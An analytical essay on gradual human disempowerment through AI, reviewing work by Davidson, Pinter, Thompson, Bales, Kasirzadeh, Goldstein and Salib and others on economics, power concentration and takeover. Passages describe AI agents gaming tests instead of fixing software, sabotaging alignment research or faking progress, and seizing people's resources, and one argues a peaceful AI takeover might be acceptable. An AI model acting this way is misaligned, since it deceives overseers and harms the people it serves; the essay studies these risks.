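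Davidson doubts that AI would stay in this intermediate state for long. Companies could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. If the systems were aligned well enough to make real progress, they would help build better-aligned successors, which would make faster progress still. If they were badly misaligned, they might sabotage the work, and the result would be an ordinary takeover. The intermediate state could last if the systems learned to produce alignment research that scored well on every test but didn't solve the problem. Davidson accepts that this could happen but thinks people would probably notice.

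He also tried to write the most convincing version of the story himself. In it, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs, while hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models for customers. People come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks. They tell themselves that AI's own projects deserve resources, partly because this belief excuses what they have to do to compete. Companies stop selling AI that gives unwelcome warnings. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that pass on a tiny benefit and divert more than 99% of what they produce to their own ends.

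Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. Cultures often change because older generations die, and he expects people to live much longer. One reply was that people usually lose their influence well before they die, when they stop working and drift out of touch. According to this reply, AI would cause almost everybody to lose influence in the same way.

Davidson tries to tell the same story with fully aligned AI, and supposes that customers prefer flattery to honesty. Companies would know how to make truthful AI but sell the flattering kind, and eventually use it themselves. The ratings that Sharma and colleagues collected give this some support, since users approved of potentially disempowering conversations more often than of average ones. But customers would also need AI to be truthful wherever they could check its answers, and Davidson thinks this truthfulness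 might carry over to answers they can't check. Employees would also have strong reasons to keep a truthful version for themselves.

Even Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is gradual only at first. He told Wiblin that he expects alignment to fail or AI to take over much faster after that. He puts the probability that humanity loses much of what it values by 2100 at 70 to 80%. That figure includes misalignment and sudden takeovers, so it doesn't measure how likely people are to lose control of aligned AI.

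### Would market prices restrain partly misaligned AI?

AI that served its owners imperfectly would lose them money, so markets might discourage it. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, tests this idea with a mathematical model.

In the model, each company owns computing capacity, and an AI agent decides how to use it. The agent divides the capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that earns it a score, such as passing a software test without fixing the software. The agent pursues both the score and the company's profit, while the owner pursues only profit but can't control the division. A disaster that destroys part of everyone's output becomes more likely as agents across the economy divert more capacity.

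Price changes discourage agents from diverting capacity. Diversion makes useful AI work scarce. It also leaves workers with less useful AI to work with, so companies want fewer workers and wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful AI work then adds more to profit, which gives agents more reason to do it.

The risk of disaster has the opposite effect, because a disaster would wipe out profits but the agent would keep its score. More diversion makes a disaster more likely, which makes the reward for useful work less certain, so agents divert even more.

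An agent that diverts anything will stop at the point where the last unit of capacity is worth the same to it in either use:

m × γY/a = ψ/(b₀ + b)

Here a is the capacity doing useful work, b is the diverted capacity, Y is output, and γ is how strongly output depends on useful AI work. The average fraction of profits that survives is m, ψ is how much the agent values the score, and b₀ affects how quickly the reward from further diversion declines. More diversion raises Y/a, which strengthens the incentive to do useful work, but it also lowers m, which weakens that incentive.

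In one of Pinter's illustrations, where a disaster destroys 99% of output, the same economy can settle at three different levels of diversion. The other two columns follow from the model's equations:

| Capacity diverted | Probability of disaster | Profits that survive on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 86% |
| 35% | 83% | 18% |
| 87% | 99% | 2% |

The more diversion agents expect, the less safe profits look and the more they divert, so expecting either a little diversion or a lot can be self-fulfilling. A middle outcome is possible but unstable, because slightly higher expectations lead to the worst outcome, where profits look almost worthless and agents divert a lot, and slightly lower ones lead to the best, where they divert little. Two economies with identical technology and AI could therefore end up very differently.

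Small differences in alignment also matter a great deal. The agents in this example would divert nothing if they valued the score 30% less, but only the worst outcome would remain if they valued it 20% more.

To find out which case is realistic, Pinter asked four leading AI models for plausible numbers for a hypothetical 10,000 software companies over one year. Each of the twelve sets of central estimates produced only one outcome, and it was fairly good: agents diverted between 1.01 and 6.63% of capacity, and the probability of disaster was between 0.10 and 1.33%. The risk of disaster increased diversion by less than 0.13 percentage points.

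This is weak evidence that markets will keep AI under control. Pinter acknowledges that the low levels of diversion were largely determined by the AI models' own guesses. Nobody has measured how much capacity real agents divert. The models also supplied 36 scenarios, two of which implied disaster probabilities of about 68% and 83%.

Wages are one of the restraints in this economy. In another of Pinter's examples, machines replace workers and the share of tasks that need people falls from 65% to 55%. Wages drop by 11%, but diversion also drops, from 11.4% of capacity to 6.6%, because useful AI work has become more valuable. That drop in diversion could disappear if companies responded by installing more AI. The restraint from wages also weakens as fewer tasks need people, and the equations for this example imply that it would vanish once no task did.

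Pinter's conclusions depend on the agent giving at least some weight to the owner's profit. If it pursued only its score, no price could restrain it. In the model, owners and workers can lose together, as claim B requires, but misaligned AI causes the loss. The model therefore does not support the idea that people would lose control of aligned AI.

### When would a powerful AI trade with people?

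In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, assumes much worse misalignment. The AI is far more capable than people, gives their welfare no weight, and wants something they own, such as zinc. Thompson asks when the AI would buy the zinc and when it would take it without paying.

An AI will buy what it wants from people rather than steal it if they can punish theft and would lose less by punishing it than by putting up with it. If the AI is too strong to punish, people may still be able to move to a rival AI's territory. Each AI then has a reason to take less, because taking too much would drive people away. Competition therefore protects people in this case, although Kulveit and colleagues blame it for people's loss of power.

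People with nowhere to go would depend on the AI's patience. Suppose it can seize everything for a gain of 100 this year, after which people have little reason to work and it can take only 10 a year. Alternatively, it can tax them for 40 every year. Thompson's condition for taxing is:

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

S is the AI's gain from seizing everything, s is what it can take each year after that, and T is the yearly tax. The AI's patience, δ, is the value it places on a gain next year compared with the same gain now. In this example, the AI prefers taxing to seizing everything if δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects AI to be very patient because it has no natural lifespan, and warns that training it to care only about the short term could backfire.

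In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves little worth stealing. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people can't punish or escape the AI and the AI is impatient.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the AI needs what people produce. Thompson argues that the AI would leave some work to people even if it could do everything better, because it would have more valuable uses for its own time. But people also take up land and energy. Suppose the AI could use that land and energy to run machines that earned it 70 a year. Seizing everything would then bring in 100 this year and 70 every year afterwards, compared with 40 a year from taxing people, so the AI would seize everything however patient it was.

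Thompson thinks a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal, though people might have to pay it to limit the damage it did. It may have little reason to steal zinc, but an AI that no longer needed human workers could still have reason to take their land and electricity.

These protections would help the owners in Davidson's future even less, because they live on dividends and produce nothing an AI could tax. They would depend entirely on the law and on the AI's obedience. If the AI became too powerful to punish and stopped obeying them, then under Thompson's model it would have no reason to go on paying them.

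## Would it be a catastrophe if people stayed comfortable?

Suppose the machines do obey and the owners do keep paying. In 2070 Marta, who has never had a job, lives in a good flat, sees a doctor whenever she wants and travels a lot. The government pays her an income from taxes on a few AI companies. She votes every four years, but the companies' owners decide everything that matters. This is relative disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues count as an enormous loss. According to 80,000 Hours, over 800 million people now live on less than $3 a day, and most of them would surely change places with Marta.

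To belong in the same category as extinction, Marta's world would have to involve a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) follows the philosopher Toby Ord in giving an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship as examples of such a loss. A world without poverty could also qualify, but only if people lost their power for good and their future was far worse than the futures they had missed.

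### Could people win their influence back?

The ancient dynasties and empires all fell eventually, which is some reason to doubt that Marta's rulers would last forever. But dynasties often fell because a ruler died, heirs quarrelled or officers changed sides. A group with an obedient AI workforce would need no officers, and its AI systems could keep carrying out its wishes after its members died. 80,000 Hours expects extreme concentration to reinforce itself, because those in power would use their AI advantage to protect their position.

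The charity also points out that almost everybody has an interest in preventing this, including most of today's powerful people, who might lose out to their rivals. This shared interest helps only while people still have some power to act on it.

Permanence is a very strong claim, though. A dictatorship that lasted 200 years would be terrible for about eight generations, but humanity could still have nearly all of its future left afterwards.

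### Who would keep Marta comfortable?

"Life can only get so bad when you're needed," Duvenaud told Wiblin. Plantation owners needed their slaves and still treated them terribly, but that need gave the owners a reason to keep the slaves alive. Marta's government has no such reason, so she depends on its goodwill.

Carvalho doubts that goodwill would last once the rich no longer had to deal with anybody else. A feudal lord stood at the top of a very unequal society, but he lived among stewards, clerks, butchers and blacksmiths, and had traditional duties towards them. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars, spends the profit on food, clothes, cooks and gardeners, and pays several kinds of tax along the way. With good enough robots, it could convert the factory to make robots that grow its food and do its housework. It would sell nothing and hire nobody,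 so the government would have no transactions to tax.

Marta's payments come out of those taxes. A government could still tax the land and the factory themselves, as many already tax property, so Carvalho's example shows a problem with today's taxes more than with taxation in general. But the family would have a strong reason to oppose the new tax, and Marta would have little to bargain with.

### When a fixed payment stops being enough

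Machines could make most things cheaper, but they can't make more land, and for a time they might use energy faster than they could add to the supply. Suppose Marta gets £30,000 a year, and £3,000 of it pays for the land and energy used to provide her food, home and heating. The machine economy grows by 10% a year. If the supply of land and energy stays fixed and their owners keep the same share of total income, land and energy prices also rise by 10% a year.

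| Year | Cost of Marta's land and energy | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £3,000 | £27,000 |
| 10 | £7,800 | £22,200 |
| 20 | £20,200 | £9,800 |
| 25 | £32,500 | Nothing, and she is £2,500 short |

For the first ten years she might not notice, because everything else she buys would be getting cheaper. The number of years until her payment no longer covers her land and energy is:

T = ln(B/c) / ln(1 + g)

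B is the payment, c is what the land and energy cost at the start, and g is the growth rate. With these numbers, T is about 24 years. It would be 78 years if the economy grew by 3% a year, and nine years if it grew by 30%.

Linking the payment to inflation might make things worse. If nine-tenths of Marta's spending went on goods that got 10% cheaper each year, and a tenth went on land and energy that got 10% more expensive, the prices she pays would fall by an average of 8% in the first year, and an inflation-linked payment would fall with them.

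A payment linked to the size of the economy would solve the problem, because it would also rise by 10% a year and land and energy would always take a tenth of it. But the payment would never become easier to afford. If output per person was £60,000 at the start, Marta's land and energy would cost 5% of that, and a century later they would still cost 5% of output per person. So Greenblatt's point that feeding everyone would take a smaller fraction of a much larger economy holds only if food prices rise more slowly than output.

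The amount of land and energy that people need might well fall, for example if machines learn to grow food on much less land. If Marta's needs fell by 5% a year, her £30,000 would last 52 years instead of 24. The example also assumes that she rents her home and owns no land.

Marta becomes poor here because nobody raises her payment, not because of growth alone. If her vote still counted, she and millions of others in the same position could insist on a rise. The best reason to worry about a comfortable loss of influence is that people without influence have no reliable way to stay comfortable. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* goes further and considers it unlikely that humans would survive for long once AI systems controlled an ever-growing share of real resources. The arithmetic shows how that could happen, but not how likely it is.

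### Does it matter who is on top?

Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote Mechanize's essay *Life after work*, objected in an April 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* that "disempowerment" could describe a world in which humans received less than 1% of all income but lived very well, as well as much worse worlds. Barnett called the first outcome "OK" and more or less the default, and the worse kind less likely.

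If the world's income grew a thousandfold and the human share fell to 1%, humans would still have ten times as much income as now. For most people, that increase would probably matter more than their rank. A shrinking share is therefore not enough to show that people will be worse off.

In January 2025, commenting on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Barnett asked whether a peaceful decline in human power might even be good from an impartial point of view, which gives nobody's interests extra weight for being human. Few people now regret the decline of the aristocracy, partly because the people who gained power mattered too. AI systems may also come to matter morally, and if they do, Barnett would let them take over more of the world, as human children do, provided they did so peacefully and lawfully.

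This depends on AI systems having experiences or interests that count morally, which nobody has established. If they have none, nobody gains from their takeover, judged from Barnett's impartial point of view. Even if they were conscious, their goals might be worthless. In a 2023 forum discussion, *Are we confident that superintelligent artificial intelligence disempowering humans would be bad?*, one commenter described a rough consensus in the field that human values are a decent stand-in for impartial value, and that goals drawn at random from all possible goals would probably do worse.

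Barnett also expects the law to protect humans among more powerful AI systems, as it protects each of us from the rest of society. Another commenter asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up laws to keep humans out of their habitats. The law works now partly because everybody is weak on their own and so wants its protection, which Barnett's comparison leaves out. AI systems that didn't need protection from humans would have less reason to maintain the law.

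The argument from impartiality also applies only to claim B. Under claim A, power passes from billions of people to a few who are no more conscious or deserving than anyone else. This is the reverse of the aristocracy losing power to the wider population, so someone who cares about everybody equally has reason to object.

### How separate harms could add up

Marta's comfort also depends on nothing else going badly wrong. Bales uses "polycrisis" to mean that AI causes several harms that make one another worse, until together they cause a catastrophe or amount to one. The harms include cyberattacks, disinformation, wider access to biological weapons, accidents, lost wages and concentrated wealth. This could start in a fairly ordinary world, where no single company or country dominates, change is slow enough for people to follow and no AI system tries to take over.

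Cyberattacks, mass job losses and false information could make one another worse by using up a society's capacity to respond. The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Suppose a much larger attack shut hospitals in a country where a third of workers had just lost their jobs. The officials who should be reopening the hospitals would be dealing with riots, and false reports about which hospitals were open would spread faster than true ones. The people with the most power to help would have private doctors and live in gated communities, so they would be slow to notice and have less reason to act.

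Inequality could also help start the riots. Bales draws on work by Peter Turchin and by Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that rising inequality makes more people compete for places among the elite. Those who fail may try to overthrow the people who succeeded, with support from others who feel left out.

Bales describes three ways this could end in an existential catastrophe. A small group might take nearly all the power and use surveillance and automated armies to keep it. Competing organisations might hand most decisions to AI that pursued narrow targets, such as GDP, at the expense of what people wanted. Or AI systems might seize control of a society too weak and divided to stop them. This might be easier if a few people already held most of the power, because the AI systems could then capture it in a single strike. Some people think this is why the Spanish conquests in the Americas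 had more success in the south, where power was concentrated, than in the north.

Most of this account depends on governments becoming weaker, but the first ending requires a state strong enough to control everybody. Bales suggests that a weak state might fall to a coup whose leaders then build a strong one. This is possible, but it adds another step to the account.

Bales also deliberately leaves out most of what could go right, as NASA engineers do when they list the ways a mission could fail. For example, a dramatic accident might lead to strict rules that prevent other harms, and AI might make governments more capable. The paper therefore makes a good case for studying these interactions, but it can't show how likely they are to end in disaster.

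*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a similar process, called accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The usual idea of an AI catastrophe is a decisive risk, the possibility of one abrupt event such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Kasirzadeh argues that Ord leaves out accumulative risks by holding that a true existential catastrophe must be a single decisive moment.

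Kasirzadeh illustrates the second kind with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Companies have resisted the taxes needed for an adequate basic income. People no longer know which news to believe, and governments watch them constantly. Then a cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars that overwhelmed governments can't stop.

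One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives the example of Covid-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But the world recovered from Covid. Interconnection explains how a disaster could spread, and it could slow recovery because no region would be left unharmed to help the others, but it doesn't explain why the damage would be permanent.

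Marta's world doesn't fit either of Kasirzadeh's types, because it has neither a sudden takeover nor a collapse. But it could be an early stage of the second type. People might live well for years while their society lost its ability to cope with a shock.

### The colonial precedent

Carvalho considers a still darker possibility, in which most people become destitute and the elite may even let them die. Governments competing with one another exempt their AI companies from ordinary rules, and the companies use cheap finance to buy up energy, logistics and much else. The companies become so closely tied to the security services that they are hard to tell apart from the state. As in Drago and Laine's intelligence curse, the elite stops paying for public schools, health care and pensions, and eventually abandons democracy too.

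Carvalho also thinks that falling investment in skills, which Kulveit and colleagues predict too, could make machines overtake people sooner. In 2023, Google DeepMind's programming system AlphaCode went from matching the median contestant in coding competitions to beating 85% of them. If that put enough pupils off programming, the system might beat 95% of the next generation without improving. Pupils who still wanted to learn would have fewer skilled people to learn from, so their abilities might suffer too.

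Carvalho thinks the closest precedent is what colonialism did to indigenous societies, and that it is a better guide to the worst case than the steam engine or the power loom. Colonial governments took land and children, and attacked religious rituals, hunting and fishing, and traditional political institutions. Many communities could no longer live as they had before, and had also lost much of what would have helped them join the new economy.

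Colonial governments did much of this by force, and often deliberately. In Carvalho's scenario, people could lose their skills without being attacked, because they had no reason to learn. The comparison is more useful for judging whether a people can regain its position. Most European colonies in Africa and Asia won independence in the three decades after 1945. The colonial rulers there had relied heavily on local workers and soldiers. In Australia and much of North America, settlers mainly wanted land, and indigenous peoples are now minorities in countries that others founded. This contrast fits the fear that people lose most when nobody needs their work, although disease and the number of settlers explain much of the difference.

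The loss of skills is also Carvalho's best argument that the elite's control would be permanent. If nobody outside the elite knew how to run a power grid or a court, people might be unable to take back control even if they got the chance. But they could still learn from books, or from AI if they had access to it, so the elite would probably have to keep knowledge from them as well.

### When would "catastrophic" and "existential" apply?

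The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed used a definition of "catastrophic" that included civilisation-scale damage to democratic norms. By that definition, Marta's world is a catastrophe even if nobody dies. If a catastrophe requires mass death or poverty, her world is one only if the payments fail or a crisis like those Bales and Kasirzadeh describe destroys her comfort.

The label "existential" is much harder to justify. Nearly everybody would have to lose their influence, with no realistic way for anyone to regain it, and whoever was in charge would have to waste most of what humanity could have achieved. Bales thinks the last condition could hold even if people's lives were tolerable, because humanity might miss much brighter futures. Missing a better future can't be enough by itself, since humanity will probably miss the best possible one under any government. The gap would have to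 be enormous. 80,000 Hours treats the possibility that the future would still be all right as a serious argument against prioritizing power concentration.

None of these three accounts gives a probability. Carvalho calls the scenario a tail risk worth considering "however unlikely" it is, and Bales claims only that a catastrophic polycrisis is plausible enough to study. In another paper, *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales says that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting it is speculative. Kasirzadeh describes a scenario without saying how likely it is. Davidson does guess a ratio for claim B, but the ratio doesn't separate comfortable outcomes from miserable ones.

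Estimating the probability of an existential catastrophe of this kind requires a separate estimate for each condition. Suppose extreme concentration has a 30% chance of happening, a 20% chance of being permanent if it happens, and a 50% chance of wasting most of humanity's potential if it is permanent. The total probability would be 3%. These figures are invented, but the total depends heavily on the chance of permanence. Raising that chance from 20% to 60% would triple the total to 9%, and there is almost no evidence for choosing between the two estimates.

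## Is capitalism the cause, or would any competing system do the same?

In Marta's world, private owners have the power. If private ownership caused this, a different economic system might prevent it. But if competition caused it, a country could abolish private ownership and its people might still end up powerless, ruled by officials and generals instead of shareholders.

### The case against capitalism

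Leggett, in *Feeding the Beast*, argues that the corporate market may already be a superintelligent machine that people have built and that threatens them. Anything that turns inputs into outputs by fixed rules counts as a computer, even if it contains no silicon. A market takes in offers to buy and sell, and coordinates production on a scale that no person could plan. According to Leggett, its only goal is a return on capital, so it values human life only where doing so helps produce that return.

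Leggett thinks limited liability, company law and competition all hold companies to this goal. Investors can lose only what they put in, so most care only about the return. The law makes managers put shareholders first, and anyone in the company who pursues something else risks their job. Companies with the highest returns then attract more capital and expand, while gentler rivals don't. *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, an older post on the blog Quiet Babylon, made a similar comparison. It suggested that pursuing profit may have improved people's lives for a long time, even though the two goals were never the same.

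The comparison helps explain how decent managers can produce bad results, but it treats the market as one agent with one plan. In the 2026 midterms, for example, people who had made their money from AI funded campaigns against each other. Company law is also less strict than Leggett suggests, since American courts rarely overrule managers who give up some profit for a plausible business reason. Limited liability and duties to shareholders are features of capitalism, but competition can exist without it. Worker cooperatives or state factories that competed for customers would also have to cut costs.

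Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, makes a more detailed argument, which amounts to an early version of claim B. In this thought experiment, engineers have solved the technical problem of alignment, and governments leave almost everything to markets. Companies grow by reinvesting the earnings they keep, so the ones that keep the most take over. In simplified form, the earnings that all companies keep are:

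RE = F − wL − (i + δ)K − g

A company can keep more of the value it produces by cutting wages or taxes, but also by cutting the dividends and interest it pays its own investors for each unit of capital. Pueyo expects competition to reduce all of these payments, which would leave owners no safer than workers.

Suppose two companies of equal size each earn 20% a year on their capital. One pays out half its earnings and grows by 10% a year, while the other pays out nothing and grows by 20%. After 20 years, the second company has 85% of their combined capital.

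That wouldn't disempower the second company's owners, though. Their shares would be worth far more, and they could sell some or vote for a dividend. Berkshire Hathaway hasn't paid a dividend since 1967, and many of its shareholders are very rich. Pueyo answers that companies with no effective owners, or with only other companies as owners, would outgrow the rest. But somebody would have to found such a company and give up any claim on it, and Pueyo doesn't explain why many people would do that.

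Pueyo also compares people who live on the profits of automated companies to parasites, which take resources from organisms with more information and control than they have. Parasites usually die in large numbers and survive by reproducing quickly, which shareholders can't do. However, shareholders, unlike parasites, have courts to enforce their claims, so their fate depends on who controls the courts.

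According to Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), Garrison Lovely's 2026 book *Obsolete* treats the replacement of workers as a political problem. Lovely blames "a tiny group of people" backed by the world's richest organisations, and notes that AI companies have been open about wanting to eliminate human labour. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) blame an economy devoted to growth. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who expects wealthy owners to replace their workers with AI and to gain while most other people lose. Hinton blames capitalism for this, not the technology.

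O'Neill and colleagues argue that building advanced AI in such an economy would mean training it to pursue endless growth, and that a superintelligent system might then treat people as resources for its own expansion. This is the weakest part of their case, because developers train models to predict text, follow instructions and complete tasks, and nobody trains them to maximise GDP. Their stronger argument is that competition, profit and speed give companies reasons to neglect safety. But capitalist countries aren't the only ones to pursue growth. Soviet planners set targets for steel and coal, and factory managers could lose their jobs for missing them.

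### The tomato harvester

Butterick argues that AI could undermine democracy by working exactly as its makers intend. The argument relies on the political theorist Langdon Winner's claim that some technologies are inherently political. Nuclear weapons are an extreme case, because no country can keep them responsibly without a strict chain of command. Other technologies don't require a particular political arrangement but strongly favour one.

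One of Winner's examples is a tomato-picking machine that the University of California, Davis, developed in the 1950s. It was expensive, but so productive that growers who couldn't afford one couldn't compete. As a result, the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and about 32,000 jobs disappeared.

Butterick expects AI to change office work in a similar way, and to hurt many owners as well as workers. A law firm that replaces its lawyers with AI saves money at first. But its rivals and new firms with lower costs can buy the same AI, so the firm soon has little to sell that clients can't get elsewhere. Butterick thinks the large firms may merge until only a handful are left, all buying from the same few AI companies. Those AI companies could also watch which of their customers' ideas made money and then take over the markets.

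People without jobs might come to depend on AI companies for free or cheap goods and services, much as workers in a Gilded Age company town depended on their employer. Butterick points out that this would weaken their legal position. The First Amendment prevents the American government from ending someone's unemployment benefit because they criticised it, but a private company could cut off its critics.

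The harvester is good evidence that an ordinary machine can concentrate an industry, but weaker evidence that capitalism is to blame. A public university developed it, and the Soviet Union concentrated its farms far more brutally. In the 1930s, the Soviet government forced most of the country's roughly 25 million peasant households into about 240,000 collective farms, partly to make use of tractors. Large machines suit large farms under either system, but the gains went to the surviving growers in California and to the state in the Soviet Union.

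Butterick's figures on American pay also suggest that capitalism can't be the whole explanation. Between 1948 and 1973, productivity grew by 96.7% and wages by 91.3%. Since then, productivity has grown by 74.4% and wages by 9.2%, though economists dispute the size of this gap. The United States was capitalist throughout, so something else, such as the strength of unions or competition from abroad, must explain why wages kept pace with productivity in the first period but not the second.

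### What Marx got wrong

Marx expected machines to put people out of work and competition for the remaining jobs to hold wages down. He also expected large capitalists to absorb small ones. In the paper *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that Marx identified real pressures but failed to see how societies would respond to them. Wages are now far higher than in Marx's time, inequality is lower, and more people share political power. Goldstein and Salib think people who worry about gradual disempowerment are making the same mistake.

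They credit markets and democracy together. Markets created jobs that nobody could have predicted, so a country of coal miners could become one with ultrasound technicians. When one owner hoarded a resource, the high price encouraged others to invent substitutes. Voters got a welfare state, and governments could break up companies that became too powerful.

Early monopolies are part of their evidence. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie gained enormous early advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates its market now. The Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911. U.S. Steel won the government's case against it in 1920 but gradually lost market share to competitors. The break-up of Standard Oil made Rockefeller richer, however, because he held shares in all the new companies and their prices rose. A great fortune can therefore outlast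 the monopoly that created it, and claim A depends more on fortunes than on monopolies.

### Does the record still apply if machines can replace workers?

The machines Marx wrote about needed people to run them, and people who lost one job could eventually do another. Butterick argues that this is why reform succeeded after the Gilded Age: industry and workers were enemies but needed each other, and people had power both as workers and as voters. Goldstein and Salib have several answers.

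They expect voters to demand redistribution, because voters do not want to starve and most would be in the same position. If the government then gave people enough money, they would remain the main customers, and companies would keep making what people wanted even if AI did nearly all the work.

Kulveit and colleagues fear that a government living on taxes from AI would have little reason to care about its citizens. Goldstein and Salib think this misreads the theory of rentier states. Hazem Beblawi, who helped develop the theory, applied it to states that live mainly on income from abroad, which only a few of their people help to collect. A Gulf government owns its oil and needs nobody's consent to sell it. A government that taxed privately owned AI would still depend on the citizens who owned it, and those owners could refuse to pay or threaten to shut down production.

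That is a fair correction, but being able to threaten to shut down the AI protects only the people who own it. If the richest 1% own most of it, only they can make that threat credibly. Goldstein and Salib reply that ownership depends on tax policy, and that generous redistribution would let ordinary people acquire AI of their own. This is somewhat circular, because people would need political power to win the redistribution that is supposed to give it to them. Redistribution could still work if voters won a large share of the gains from AI before they lost their jobs.

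Their strongest answer comes from selectorate theory and doesn't depend on who owns the AI. In this theory, leaders want to stay in office and must satisfy a "winning coalition", the people whose support keeps them there. Suppose a leader has £1 billion, which could either provide clean water for the whole country, worth £200 to each person, or be shared among supporters. A dictator who needs 1,000 generals and officials can give each of them £1 million, so they will prefer the money. A leader who needs 10 million voters could give each of them only £100, so the water would win more support. With these numbers, the water becomes the better choice once the coalition exceeds five million people.

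Automation doesn't change this calculation for a leader who has to win elections. Goldstein and Salib say that even if a single company owned all the AI, voters could easily elect a government that would seize or heavily regulate it. They think this arrangement would be stable because the people producing most of the wealth would be a small minority of voters.

A dictator could replace the 1,000 generals and officials with machines and would then have to satisfy almost nobody. In Forethought's interview *Liberalism Forever*, the two discuss how loyal AI officials and soldiers could make autocracy more competitive. Their case therefore depends on elections continuing to decide who governs, which the leverage theory of democracy gives us reason to doubt.

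Goldstein and Salib give some reasons why rulers might still have to compromise. New weapons could make ordinary people more able to threaten the state, as Trammell and Patel also suggest. AI soldiers and officials might have their own goals, and if they were poor, they might also want redistribution. But a ruler whose army has its own goals has lost control of it, and there is little reason to assume the army would side with the public.

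They are also less sure than Kulveit and colleagues that wages would collapse. Suppose computing is scarce, and an AI system can use an hour of it either to do drug research worth £400 or to plan a garden. Nobody would use that hour on a garden for less than £400, so a human designer could charge nearly £400 for a plan of the same quality. The more valuable the drug research became, the more the designer could charge. If computing became so plentiful that an extra hour earned only £2, the designer would get no more than £2. The argument also fails if AI needs the same scarce land or energy as people, because the designer's food and housing might then cost more than the designer could earn.

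Marx's failed forecast is a good reason to distrust any prediction that ignores how people will respond. It is weaker evidence that their responses will succeed again, because employers and armies still needed most of the population in every industrial country that adapted.

### Competition without capitalists

*Capitalism is only the first of our problems*, an online forum post, argues that employers, whatever their personal values, have to choose the cheapest worker of a given quality, human or AI, as in the insurance example. Its author considers the alignment of AI more important than the economic system. The same reasoning applies to governments with powerful rivals and doesn't require anyone to own shares. In a podcast interview published by Qureshi, one guest compares organisations with AI to companies ten or a hundred times the size of those without it, and includes states among the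 competitors.

Duvenaud goes further and attributes the success of Western societies to this competition. He told 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated their people well for two or three centuries because they needed them, and because freedom and private property were the most effective way to produce growth. If he's right, states adopted markets and democracy partly because these made them strong. Once machines do the work and the fighting, a different system might make states stronger, and competition would then work against free societies.

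The Soviet Union shows that competition can push a state without capitalists towards automating even the decision to launch nuclear weapons. In the 1980s it built Perimeter, a system that could order nuclear retaliation if an American attack had killed the country's leaders. The designers considered making the system fully automatic but left the final choice to a few officers in a bunker, so competition didn't force the government to remove people altogether.

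Pueyo's argument about reinvestment also applies to states. Under Stalin, the Soviet government kept food and clothing scarce while it built steel mills and weapons factories, because it feared falling behind hostile countries. A country that gave up growth on its own would have the same fear. If its economy stood still while a rival economy of equal size grew by 5% a year, the rival economy would be 2.7 times as large after 20 years. O'Neill and colleagues want the world to govern AI as a commons, which would ease this problem only if rival countries agreed to it.

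Such agreements are harder to reach between states than between companies. In the freight example, one law could have required both Harrow and Castle to keep human approval. Nobody can pass a law that binds two rival armies, so they have to rely on treaties. Checking whether an enemy's software still needs human approval may be much harder than counting its missiles.

The pressure to automate civilian work is weaker, though. A tax office that keeps its human staff costs more to run, but the country won't lose a war because of it. Soviet factory managers often kept more workers than they needed, since they gained little from dismissals and might need the extra workers to meet the next target. So state ownership can slow automation outside the armed forces, though this usually lowers output.

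### Three systems compared

The table compares an economy of private companies with two alternatives. The state-owned economy belongs to a one-party state, like the Soviet Union, in a world of rival states. The world planner is an imaginary single authority, probably using very capable AI, that runs the world's economy.

| | Market economy with elections | State-owned economy | Single world planner |
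|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure to automate | Strong, because slower companies lose customers | Strong in the armed forces, weaker in factories and offices | Weak, because there are no rivals |
| Who holds the surplus | Owners of capital, after tax | Officials who control the state | Whoever controls the planner |
| Who can remove the rulers | Voters, if elections still decide who governs | Rivals in the party or the army | Possibly nobody |

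Arbel, Goldstein and Salib point out in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that the returns from automating human work will have to "flow *somewhere*". Abolishing private ownership would send them to the state, which would make controlling the state more valuable. Butterick's example is Venezuela, a stable democracy from 1958 until the 1990s. Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998, put loyalists in charge of the national oil company and spent its income on social programmes. These made him popular, which helped him end term limits and take control of the courts. Norway also created a state oil company and stayed democratic, so state ownership doesn't have to end this way, but it does give the people who hold political power the economic power too.

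A single world planner would handle the pressure to automate best, because it could choose the lower level of automation that the competing companies in *The AI Layoff Trap* would all prefer but can't reach. Fifteenth-century China had a similar kind of central control. When its rulers ended their great ocean voyages, nobody else in the empire could restart them. Europe had competing states, so Columbus could try Spain after Portugal turned him down.

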